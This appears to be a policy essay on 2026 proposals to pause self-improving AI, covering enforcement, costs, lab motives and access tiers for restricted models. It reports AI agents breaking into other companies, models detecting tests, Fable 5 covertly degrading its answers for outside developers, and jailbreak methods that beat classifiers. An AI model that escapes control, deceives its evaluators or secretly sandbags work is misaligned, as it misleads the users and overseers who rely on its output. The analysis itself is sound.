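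Supporters of a pause argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a test can find a dangerous ability only after someone has built a model that has it. By then the lab's staff may be using the model, or someone may have stolen it. Preventing the next training run would not make this model safe, so governments would have to control how people run existing AI as well as how they train new AI, which would take much more intrusive checks. A model that can automate AI research is especially difficult to deal with, because it could find training methods that need less compute and so undermine the limits on training.

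Delay would also make any later agreement harder to enforce. There would be more chips to find, and governments that had come to see AI as decisive might have built secret data centres.

The claim about prediction is too strong, and Scher and colleagues cite no evidence for it. Labs can use the amount of training compute to forecast fairly well how accurately a model will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting particular abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, and a trigger for a pause would have to track those abilities. Tests after training are imperfect too, because some models can detect that they are being tested. So the weaker claim that labs may not know about a dangerous ability until a model has it is probably right.

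The warning may still come in time. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other companies when it learned in July that they would do so, the kind of late discovery that Scher and colleagues worry about. But the victims could recover, and a week later over 1,000 employees of AI companies were asking for ways to slow down. Whether there is time to act on a warning depends on how fast AI is advancing and how long it takes to stop.

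Suppose governments agree to stop AI development when a model reaches a certain level of ability. They set this trigger 12 months of progress, at the 2025 pace, below the level that would be catastrophic. If labs finish a new model every 4 months, the first one to reach the trigger may already be up to 4 months' progress past it. If it then takes 6 months to negotiate a halt, AI has gone at most 10 months' progress past the trigger, and the world is safe with 2 months to spare. But if AI research has become twice as fast, those 10 months on the calendar bring 20 months' worth of progress, and the halt comes too late. In general, a trigger works only if

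v × (c + r) < m

where v is the speed of progress compared with 2025, c is the time between models, r is the time needed to stop and m is the margin between the trigger and catastrophe.

This is a good argument for preparing a pause, because preparation shortens r. If labs could stop within a month of the trigger, the plan would work as long as progress was less than 2.4 times as fast as in 2025. But the outside assessment of Anthropic found that its development in autumn 2026 was already about twice as fast as a year before, and self-improvement could raise that number quickly. Nobody knows m either. A government that wants to be confident of stopping in time therefore has to set a low trigger, and if it is cautious enough, today's models will already have passed that trigger and the pause would have to start now.

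The argument doesn't show that 2026 is the right time to stop. Uncertainty about what the next model could do was just as good a reason to stop in 2023, when, in Amodei's view, models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. To justify stopping at a particular point, one also has to show that the next step is unusually dangerous. AI that speeds up its own development is plausibly such a step, which makes the case stronger now than in 2023.

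The use of AI agents for AI research also creates a problem for the draft treaty. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so it was reasonable to let people keep using them while inspectors concentrated on training. A year later, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out a good deal of AI research. Under a treaty signed today, inspectors would have to check how labs were using the models they already have, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid by acting early.

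### What a halt would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing losses on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers, but they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny. As a last resort, the agreement would let member countries sabotage or bomb data centres to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

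Ralston thinks the world could keep many of AI's benefits under a halt. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would still advance, and businesses have barely begun to use the general models that exist. That reduces the loss from a halt but doesn't eliminate it, because nobody knows how many useful discoveries would need a more capable general model.

Rough arithmetic shows how much a halt would have to lower the chance of human extinction to be worth it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a halt delays this by ten years. The delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With a little over 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves more than 80 million lives on average, even ignoring future generations.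 On these invented assumptions, the halt is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

Someone who puts the danger from self-improving AI at 10% and expects a treaty halting it to work will think a halt is easily justified, while someone who puts the danger at 0.5% will oppose a halt however well it works. People who agree that the danger is high may still disagree about how much of it a halt would remove. If a secret project carries on, or researchers make little progress on alignment in the meantime, a halt mostly postpones the danger.

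It is also unclear who would support a halt. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one, though they expect that leaders who understood the danger would act. Campaigners can cite a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a project of the Future of Life Institute, in which 80% of voters supported an approach where AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, children are protected and companies are held accountable for harm. The poll is poor evidence of support for a halt, because these aims are hard to object to and a voter can share all of them while still wanting new models.

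### Stopping now or keeping the option

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and the people who want to stop now largely agree about the danger. They differ most about what to do when the evidence is unclear, as it may be for years. Those who want only the option to pause would let labs continue until there is a good reason to stop. Brakel, Ralston, and Scher and colleagues would make labs stop until they can give good reason to think that continuing is safe.

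They also disagree about how alignment research is likely to succeed. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for it, and Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might help. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will work, because early systems may not be clever enough to align superintelligence, and systems that are clever enough may be misaligned themselves and so can't be trusted to help. Without that help the work could take decades, which is why they ask for so much time. If AI does turn out to be good at alignment research, a halt on more capable models could slow the research needed to end the halt.

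For the next year or so, the two groups could still support much of the same work. Brakel wants governments to invest in verification technology while companies limit self-improvement, and the first stage of Scher and colleagues' path includes research on that technology. *Pacing the Frontier* also asked for technical tools. The two groups disagree about what labs may do while those tools are being built.

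## The case against a pause

Some opponents of a pause think self-improving AI is a false alarm, so there is nothing to pause. Others take it seriously and fear that a pause would give the lead to someone less careful. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because anyone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has little cause to worry about a rival getting six months ahead. Other critics care most about what people would lose by waiting, and many distrust Anthropic, which asked for the option of a pause three days after it filed to sell shares to the public.

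### Whether there is anything to pause

Anthropic's June essay warned that people could lose control of AI that builds its own successors. The evidence it gave was mostly that Anthropic's engineers were producing far more code with Claude's help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called this a "bait and switch". In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he says that people have coding tools that help them build better AI, but not artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything a person can without supervision. He thinks building such a machine will take new ideas, which faster coding "entirely under human control" does not supply.

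Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, similarly thinks the figures show that AI is helpful but do not show "a great leap" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), said the real gap is verification. If an AI system cannot evaluate its own inventions, self-improvement may stop after the first loop.

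Marcus is right about the June figures, because a lab could write eight times as much code without getting better models any sooner. But even if AI only does the engineering and runs the experiments, researchers can try more of their own ideas, and that may be how they find the new ones Marcus thinks are missing. Anthropic's development speed had doubled by autumn, which is some evidence that this is happening.

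The phrase "entirely under human control" also became harder to defend in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". But the incident provides little evidence about self-improvement, as opposed to control.

Marcus does not reject the whole proposal. He wrote that the argument for slowing down "should be considered", and he and Anthropic agree that full self-improvement has not arrived. To show that the preparations Anthropic asked for are unnecessary, a critic would have to argue that full self-improvement will take longer to arrive than to prepare for.

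The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects both a pause and the premise behind it. It points out that humans are still around three years after the 2023 letter. It says that most people who predicted extinction have retreated to the claim that AI will eliminate all jobs, while American unemployment is only 4.3%. It also disputes that self-improving software would become autonomous and all-powerful. Its director, Mueller, argues in *The Myth of AGI* that such fears rest on fallacies.

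The Project makes a separate case against a moratorium. Every government and computer firm would need to comply, and some don't want to. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union do not trust one another enough to stop, and they would not want foreign inspectors to examine their most advanced systems. Whoever leads in AI expects military and commercial advantages, so everyone has a strong incentive to defect. Even if inspectors caught every violation, the governments that complied could not force a large power to stop. A moratorium that worked would also require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

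Anthropic's answer is to do research on verification. The Project thinks this misses the main obstacle, which is getting rival states to commit. It bases this view on its own attempt to help create a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what the organisation would have to do, but rival states would not commit to it.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence against a pause. Someone in 2023 who thought AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the next three years, and a much higher chance later, would still have expected to reach 2026 without one, with about 97% confidence. The unemployment rate is not much better evidence, because the leading labs employ only a few thousand researchers and could automate their work without visibly changing national figures.

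The argument that a pause could not be enforced is much stronger, but it assumes a pause needs more enforcement than it does. Most firms cannot build a frontier model, so a pause could start with the few that can. Great powers have also kept arms agreements that nobody could enforce. Each side complied because the other would otherwise have resumed building, and a joint pause would rely on the same threat. The Project's experience with cyberattacks is a reason to doubt that rival states would agree to a joint pause.

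### Who would gain from a pause

Amodei opposes a pause largely because he thinks democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the technology analyst Rob Enderle thinks a global pause is practically impossible because economic incentives and national security keep the main players from slowing down. Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that AI is now so central to the rivalry between the United States and China that complying with a pause would be "strategically irrational for either party".

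Supporters of a conditional pause, including Anthropic, accept that stopping alone could leave the world less safe, so they want labs to stop only together and with checks. Amodei would instead give up part of the American lead to go more slowly. Mowshowitz, who usually finds Amodei too complacent, agrees with him here because the United States has other ways to restrain China.

How strong the objection is depends on how much worse the rival is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab stays in front and 20% if a careless one overtakes it. A joint pause that holds would lower the chance to 5%. But if the careless lab cheats successfully, it takes the lead and the chance is 20%. If f is the probability that the pause fails in this way, the average risk with a pause is

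5(1 − f) + 20f = 5 + 15f

per cent. This is below 10% if f is less than a third. These numbers are invented, but they help to explain who makes the objection. If the careless lab is three times as dangerous as that, at 60%, the pause is worth trying only if f is below about 9%. If the two labs are equally dangerous, at 10% each, a failed pause is no worse than no pause, so it is always worth trying. People who trust Anthropic much more than its rivals therefore have the best reason to worry about a pause that fails. People who think all the labs are about equally reckless shouldn't find the objection very persuasive.

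Hahn's claim is right about a government that would rather race than see both sides stop, but better checks could persuade a government that only fears being cheated. Hahn adds that nuclear arms control worked by managing deployed weapons and never paused physics research. That is a fair warning that a pause has little precedent, but controlling deployment instead would be no easier, because a lab can use a model to build its successor without ever deploying it to customers.

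In June, Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Elon Musk would never agree to one. By mid-September, Musk had joined the other lab leaders in calling for a slowdown. He may not have meant it, but confident predictions that certain people would never even discuss a slowdown have soon proved wrong.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei himself gives one of the best accounts of the harm a delay could do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about AI, a pause would mean that some people alive today die of diseases that a slightly earlier model would have helped to cure, and nothing after the pause could make up for those deaths.

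A delay would also reduce economic output. Suppose advanced AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 5%, and a pause postpones this by one year. The economy would then be about 3% smaller than without the pause for as long as the faster growth lasts, or roughly $900 billion a year for an economy the size of America's.

Connor Martin, who used to help run the US Treasury's reviews of foreign investment, worries more about the immediate economic shock. He cites a projection that investment in AI will account for as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after the September calls for a slowdown. Martin argues that a decision that hurts the leading labs would therefore probably affect the whole American economy.

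Some of this cost is smaller than it looks, because investment is money spent in the hope of later benefits, and data centres could still run existing models for customers during a pause on training and research. But investors are also paying for models that do not exist yet, and they would spend less if those models were a long way off. The more the economy comes to depend on that spending, the more a sudden stop will hurt, so governments that expect to have to slow down at all have a reason to begin early and gradually.

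The more important reply is that a catastrophe would destroy the benefits that a delay only postpones. This is why Amodei can expect so much from AI and still want to slow it down. A delay of a few months is easy to justify if it appreciably lowers the chance of losing control, but a delay of decades is much harder, since most people now alive would miss many of the cures.

The harm a pause would do depends on how long it lasts, which Anthropic has not said. Hahn asks what researchers would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would verify it. Without an answer, he argues, "a pause is merely a deferral". He also doubts that time alone would improve how AI is governed, because officials and analysts already rely on AI in their work and may be losing the judgement needed to regulate it. Scher and colleagues give conditions for ending the halt they propose, but these could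 take decades to meet, so they do little to reassure someone who objects to the harm a pause would do.

A pause would also give power to whoever enforces it. Mueller, in *It's just distributed computing*, argues that AI is a varied set of applications running on the world's ordinary computing systems, with no clear boundary that a regulator could control. According to *Rethinking AI governance* (2025), what most people call AI governance presumes control over data, chips, cloud providers and software. The Internet Governance Project fears that national security agencies will take on much of this control. Two days before Anthropic's June essay, an American executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government confidential access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Project compares this to the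 1970s decision to classify encryption as a weapon, after which the government tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians. It thinks Anthropic's warnings encourage the government to see AI as a weapon too.

How much power the enforcers would need depends on the length and scope of the pause. Checking a few companies for several months requires access to their data centres and staff. A halt lasting decades has to account for training becoming steadily cheaper, which is why the draft treaty restricts research and publishing. The worry about surveillance is therefore a serious objection to that treaty but a weaker one to a short pause by the largest labs.

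Letting the race continue may concentrate power as well. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, opposes slowing self-improvement and wants to "open it up and democratize it", in comments that Willison (2026) reposted in June. He worries about a top lab using its best model for research while stopping others from doing the same. His remedy would spread power, but it would also increase the number of people who could cause a disaster if self-improvement is as dangerous as Anthropic fears.

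### Anthropic's motives

In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering on 1 June and published its essay on 4 June. Fudan University notes that safety distinguishes Anthropic's brand, so a warning just before a share sale is good marketing, and the data in the warning also advertise its models' capabilities. Anthropic released two new models five days after the essay.

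Giansiracusa thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed and that the essay was not "a genuine call to slow down". Futurism considers the call convenient because a pause would cement Anthropic's lead. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market or only to slow its competitors. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to bring in rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a race costing billions may not be the best thing to sell to investors.

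These accusations are not all consistent with each other. If a pause would cement Anthropic's lead, the company has a selfish reason to want one, and its call may be sincere. The charge that it secretly wants to go at full speed assumes that it expects the pause never to happen. A pause would also not obviously benefit the leader, because a lab whose best model helps it pull further ahead gives up more by stopping than its rivals do. The leader gains if it expects its rivals to catch up soon, or if everyone else stops and it finds a way around the rules.

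Karpf, who studies what technology executives write, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's, but Anthropic went ahead in November. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported that the sale was a record and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to Anthropic (2026), investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total, by the closing on 20 November.

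Ten days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run. A cynic could point out that the company had already received the money, though a defender could reply that the delay risked disappointing its new public shareholders.

In his November essay Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some evidence supports this. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department remove the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

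The Fudan commentary also treats it as suspicious that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter, but that fits his view that a pause would have been little use so early. As late as January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) criticised people who had called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. Amodei says the events of the summer changed his mind. Those events explain his own September essay better than his company's, which came out before most of them, although the company was then asking only for the option to pause.

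The motive should change how much weight people give Anthropic's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that self-improvement will soon be seriously dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not, so a warning from that expert should raise your estimate to 50%. A company that profits from warnings might give one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 14%. At worst, a self-interested warning provides no evidence and should leave your estimate unchanged.

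Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic's competitors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI called self-improvement potentially dangerous in December 2025. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI also has shares to sell, so it may have the same motive to advertise, but it has less reason than Anthropic to want a pause while Anthropic is ahead.

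Other parts of the case, such as the reasoning about why labs race, can be judged on their merits regardless of who published them. Anthropic's interests matter more for the details, such as which models a rule covers and who does the checking. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside labs, and expects many of them to end up applying for jobs there. He argues that bank supervisors are effective only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November proposals would require the evaluators by law, which answers part of this objection. Karpf objects to letting the companies write the rules, but he also criticizes the race, calling it "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

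Who proposes a pause can also affect whether others accept it. On the day the June essay was published, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to help the agency use the Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. Hahn does not think this or the share sale disqualifies the company, but the NSA work would give Chinese officials an obvious reason to distrust a pause designed by Anthropic.

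Howard suggests a test of sincerity for a lab that has the best model and says the world should slow down. The lab should prevent its own staff from using that model for frontier research. He thinks the frontier would then stop advancing, because only labs that were behind would be using the model for that research. That would hold only until one of them caught up. Still, a company that accepted this rule would give up part of its lead, which is hard to explain as marketing.

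## Limiting who may use the strongest models

Anthropic has done roughly the opposite of what Howard suggests. Its researchers use its strongest model to build the next one, but when outsiders ask that model for help with some kinds of frontier AI development, a weaker model answers. This limit is part of a larger system of access tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI built their tiers mainly to keep computer criminals and would-be makers of biological weapons from using their models' most dangerous abilities.

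### How access tiers work

A lab can offer two levels of access to a single model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on their safety and testing, describes them as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards on subjects such as hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards, and only vetted users can get it.

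The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. If someone asks Fable 5 for a program that exploits a flaw in a bank's software, a classifier flags the request and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, handles it instead. The user sees a notice about the switch. Opus also has safeguards, so it may refuse. More than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no switch, according to Anthropic's launch post, which Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open-weight models, quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

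Attack is hard to tell from defence because an engineer checking her own company's software for flaws may ask exactly what a thief would ask. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these extra blocks a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only material in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, is much more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

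Cautious classifiers block many harmless requests. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. These numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever dangerous requests are rare. A lab can block fewer harmless requests by building a better classifier or by letting more dangerous requests through. It can also find out who its users are and relax the classifier for the ones it trusts, which is why labs have a vetted tier.

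Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should allow and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could then help people understand their symptoms or lab results, but it still could not do professional research in virology, toxicology or drug design, because the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

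### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

OpenAI introduced a vetting programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In tests, the model reproduced a flaw and wrote a working exploit for it on the first attempt 83.1% of the time.

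Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. It called the effort Project Glasswing. The eleven companies it named at the start included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months.

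By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

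A head start is useful only if the flaws are fixed in time, and Anthropic found that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Suppose software maintainers can fix 800 of the 10,000 flaws each month. If rivals release a similar model after 6 months, 5,200 flaws will remain for attackers to look for. If they release it after 12 months, 400 will remain. The benefit of holding a model back therefore depends heavily on how far behind the other labs are, which the lab can't control.

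OpenAI admitted many more people. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was extending its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also offered its most trusted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes what the levels allowed a month later. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write code to exploit a known flaw, but it offered to help check whether a system had the flaw. Vetted defenders could get the code and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but the model would not attack a live system for them. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also attack live systems, for a small group of users with permission to test them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not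 expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary model.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. In its launch post, it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but admitted that they were stricter than would be ideal. The most likely explanation is that the company had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones.

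Biological weapons were the other main reason for restricting the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expert, but could probably speed up a well-resourced team working on a novel weapon and make it more likely to succeed. Anthropic was less sure of this judgement than it had been for earlier models. It also thought that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt might well gain access to the model's unrestricted abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Access tiers don't protect against theft, because a thief can run the model without classifiers.

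Anthropic updated both models in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a new way for life scientists to apply for looser biology safeguards. It also describes a compromise between the tiers. Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos 5.1, so any large business customer can benefit from the restricted model without being able to direct it freely.

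In October Anthropic divided its vetting scheme for security work into three levels, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access. Anthropic considers what work an applicant does, whether it can confirm who they are, how good their security is, and whether somebody might force them to hand over access. Approved organisations may use the model on their own software but need separate permission to use it on a customer's.

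Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, work the same way. By then the gap between the tiers was narrow on work that doesn't trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research by AI agents.

### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable 5's launch post listed three areas where a weaker model would answer instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. But the system card disclosed another limit, on the development of frontier language models, that would not be visible to users.

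The limit covered tasks such as building the systems that feed data into pretraining, spreading a training run across many computers, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with these tasks, but less well than it could. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the user's request before the model read it, altering the model's internal activity as it worked, or retraining a small part of the weights.

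Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It would affect a larger share of those organisations' own requests, about 30% if each sent an average number. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share was probably lower.

Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. It worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but such a ban does little to stop people who ignore rules, and a technical limit would restrain them too.

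In the same system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and that it had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of progress because of AI. These findings are consistent with its reason for the limit, since a tool can speed up a rival without replacing anyone. But they make it harder to argue that the danger was so urgent that Anthropic had to hide what it was doing.

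The limit applied only to outsiders, and Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos 5 as before. They had used it extensively before its release, and the system card describes some of that work, including an investigation of a new way to steer a model's behaviour.

The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. Lambert called it appalling to lose the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy had greatly strengthened the argument that labs exaggerate the dangers of AI to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI against cancer and Alzheimer's would get worse help. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) objects to a model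 that quietly corrupts its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

Neyshabur's objection goes beyond the limit Anthropic described, because a model for studying cancer is not a frontier language model. But because the limit was hidden, nobody outside the company could check that it stayed within its stated scope. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that classifiers often flag work they are not meant to, and that Anthropic has improved earlier ones partly because users complained. Users can't complain about a hidden limit's mistakes because they can't see them. Much AI safety research involves training or examining language models, so safety researchers could not tell whether the limit covered their work, and some were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

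Their reluctance was reasonable even if the limit rarely affected them. Suppose a researcher thinks any given request has a 5% chance of triggering the limit, which always produces a bad answer, and that the model otherwise gives a bad answer 10% of the time. Then about a third of the bad answers she gets are bad on purpose, and she can't tell which. She has to check every answer much more carefully or use another model.

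There was a serious argument for secrecy. People who look for jailbreaks often use software that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the ones that get closest to working. A visible refusal shows that a prompt has failed, while a slightly worse answer gives the software much less information. The UK's AI Security Institute had recently used visible refusals in this way to defeat some of Anthropic's classifiers. But Anthropic was willing to use visible limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful jailbreak could do much more immediate harm, so it is hard to see why AI development needed the stronger protection of secrecy.

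On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic gave in. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson told Fortune. From that week, requests that triggered the limit would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead, as requests that triggered the hacking and biology limits already did. The company warned that users might see more classifier mistakes as a result.

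The change ended the secrecy but kept the limit. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz agreed with this, reasoning that Anthropic had legitimate commercial and safety reasons to stop others from using its best model to build frontier models. Lambert also welcomed the change but did not think it fully restored the trust Anthropic had lost.

### What applies to AI developers now

In late 2026 the limit still applied to Fable 5.2 and its predecessors. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules, which vary by subject.

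| Request to a Fable model | What happens | Can vetted users have the limit relaxed? |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools for cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 answers | Yes, through the Cyber Verification Program |
| Research biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Yes, through the Life Sciences Verification Program |
| A narrow set of frontier AI development tasks | Opus 5 answers | No public way to apply |
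| Extracting the model's private reasoning | The system blocks the request | No public way to apply |

The AI development tasks that Anthropic blocks include building the infrastructure for training across many computers, designing AI chips, and writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that runs a model's calculations efficiently on a chip. These are examples, so Anthropic may well block others too.

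People who use Claude through an app see a notice when the model changes. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal marked as relating to frontier models, and can set up an automatic switch to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this refusal. Anthropic charges for these refusals to make it expensive to probe the classifier with large numbers of prompts. It charges only in areas where it finds that the classifiers rarely flag harmless requests.

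A hospital that defends its own network or a biologist who develops vaccines can apply to Anthropic for looser limits, but the company offers no such programme to AI developers, including those who work on safety. It may make private exceptions, but none appear in its public rules.

Anthropic has given several reasons for the limit, and they imply different exceptions. If the worry is developers with poor safeguards, Anthropic should be willing to exempt a lab whose safeguards are as good as its own. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June the company added a national-security reason, which was to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips and erode the American lead. That would explain the rule about non-standard chips, but it is no reason to refuse an American university. Of these reasons, only the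 ban on competing models would apply equally to every rival.

This is some evidence that commercial interests shaped the rule, but it isn't conclusive, because AI developers would be difficult to vet. To judge a rival's safeguards, Anthropic would need to see confidential details of how the rival trains its models, which both companies might want to avoid. A blanket rule is much simpler to run. But a university's safety researchers would be easier to vet than a rival company, and Anthropic already vets biologists, whose work could do great harm if misused.

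The limit probably slows rivals only a little. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as good at running machine-learning experiments and improving the results step by step, which is a large part of AI research. Suppose a rival spends a fifth of its time on tasks that the limit covers, and that Fable makes research twice as fast while the weaker model makes it 1.6 times as fast. Work that takes 100 days without AI would then take 50 days with unrestricted use of Fable and 52.5 days with the limit. A rival with a strong model of its own would lose even less. The limit matters more to a developer with no good alternative, or to one whose main business is AI chips.

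### When the government set the tier

For just under three weeks in June, the US government decided who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June it placed both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, in effect creating a tier based on citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

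The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's first partners. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

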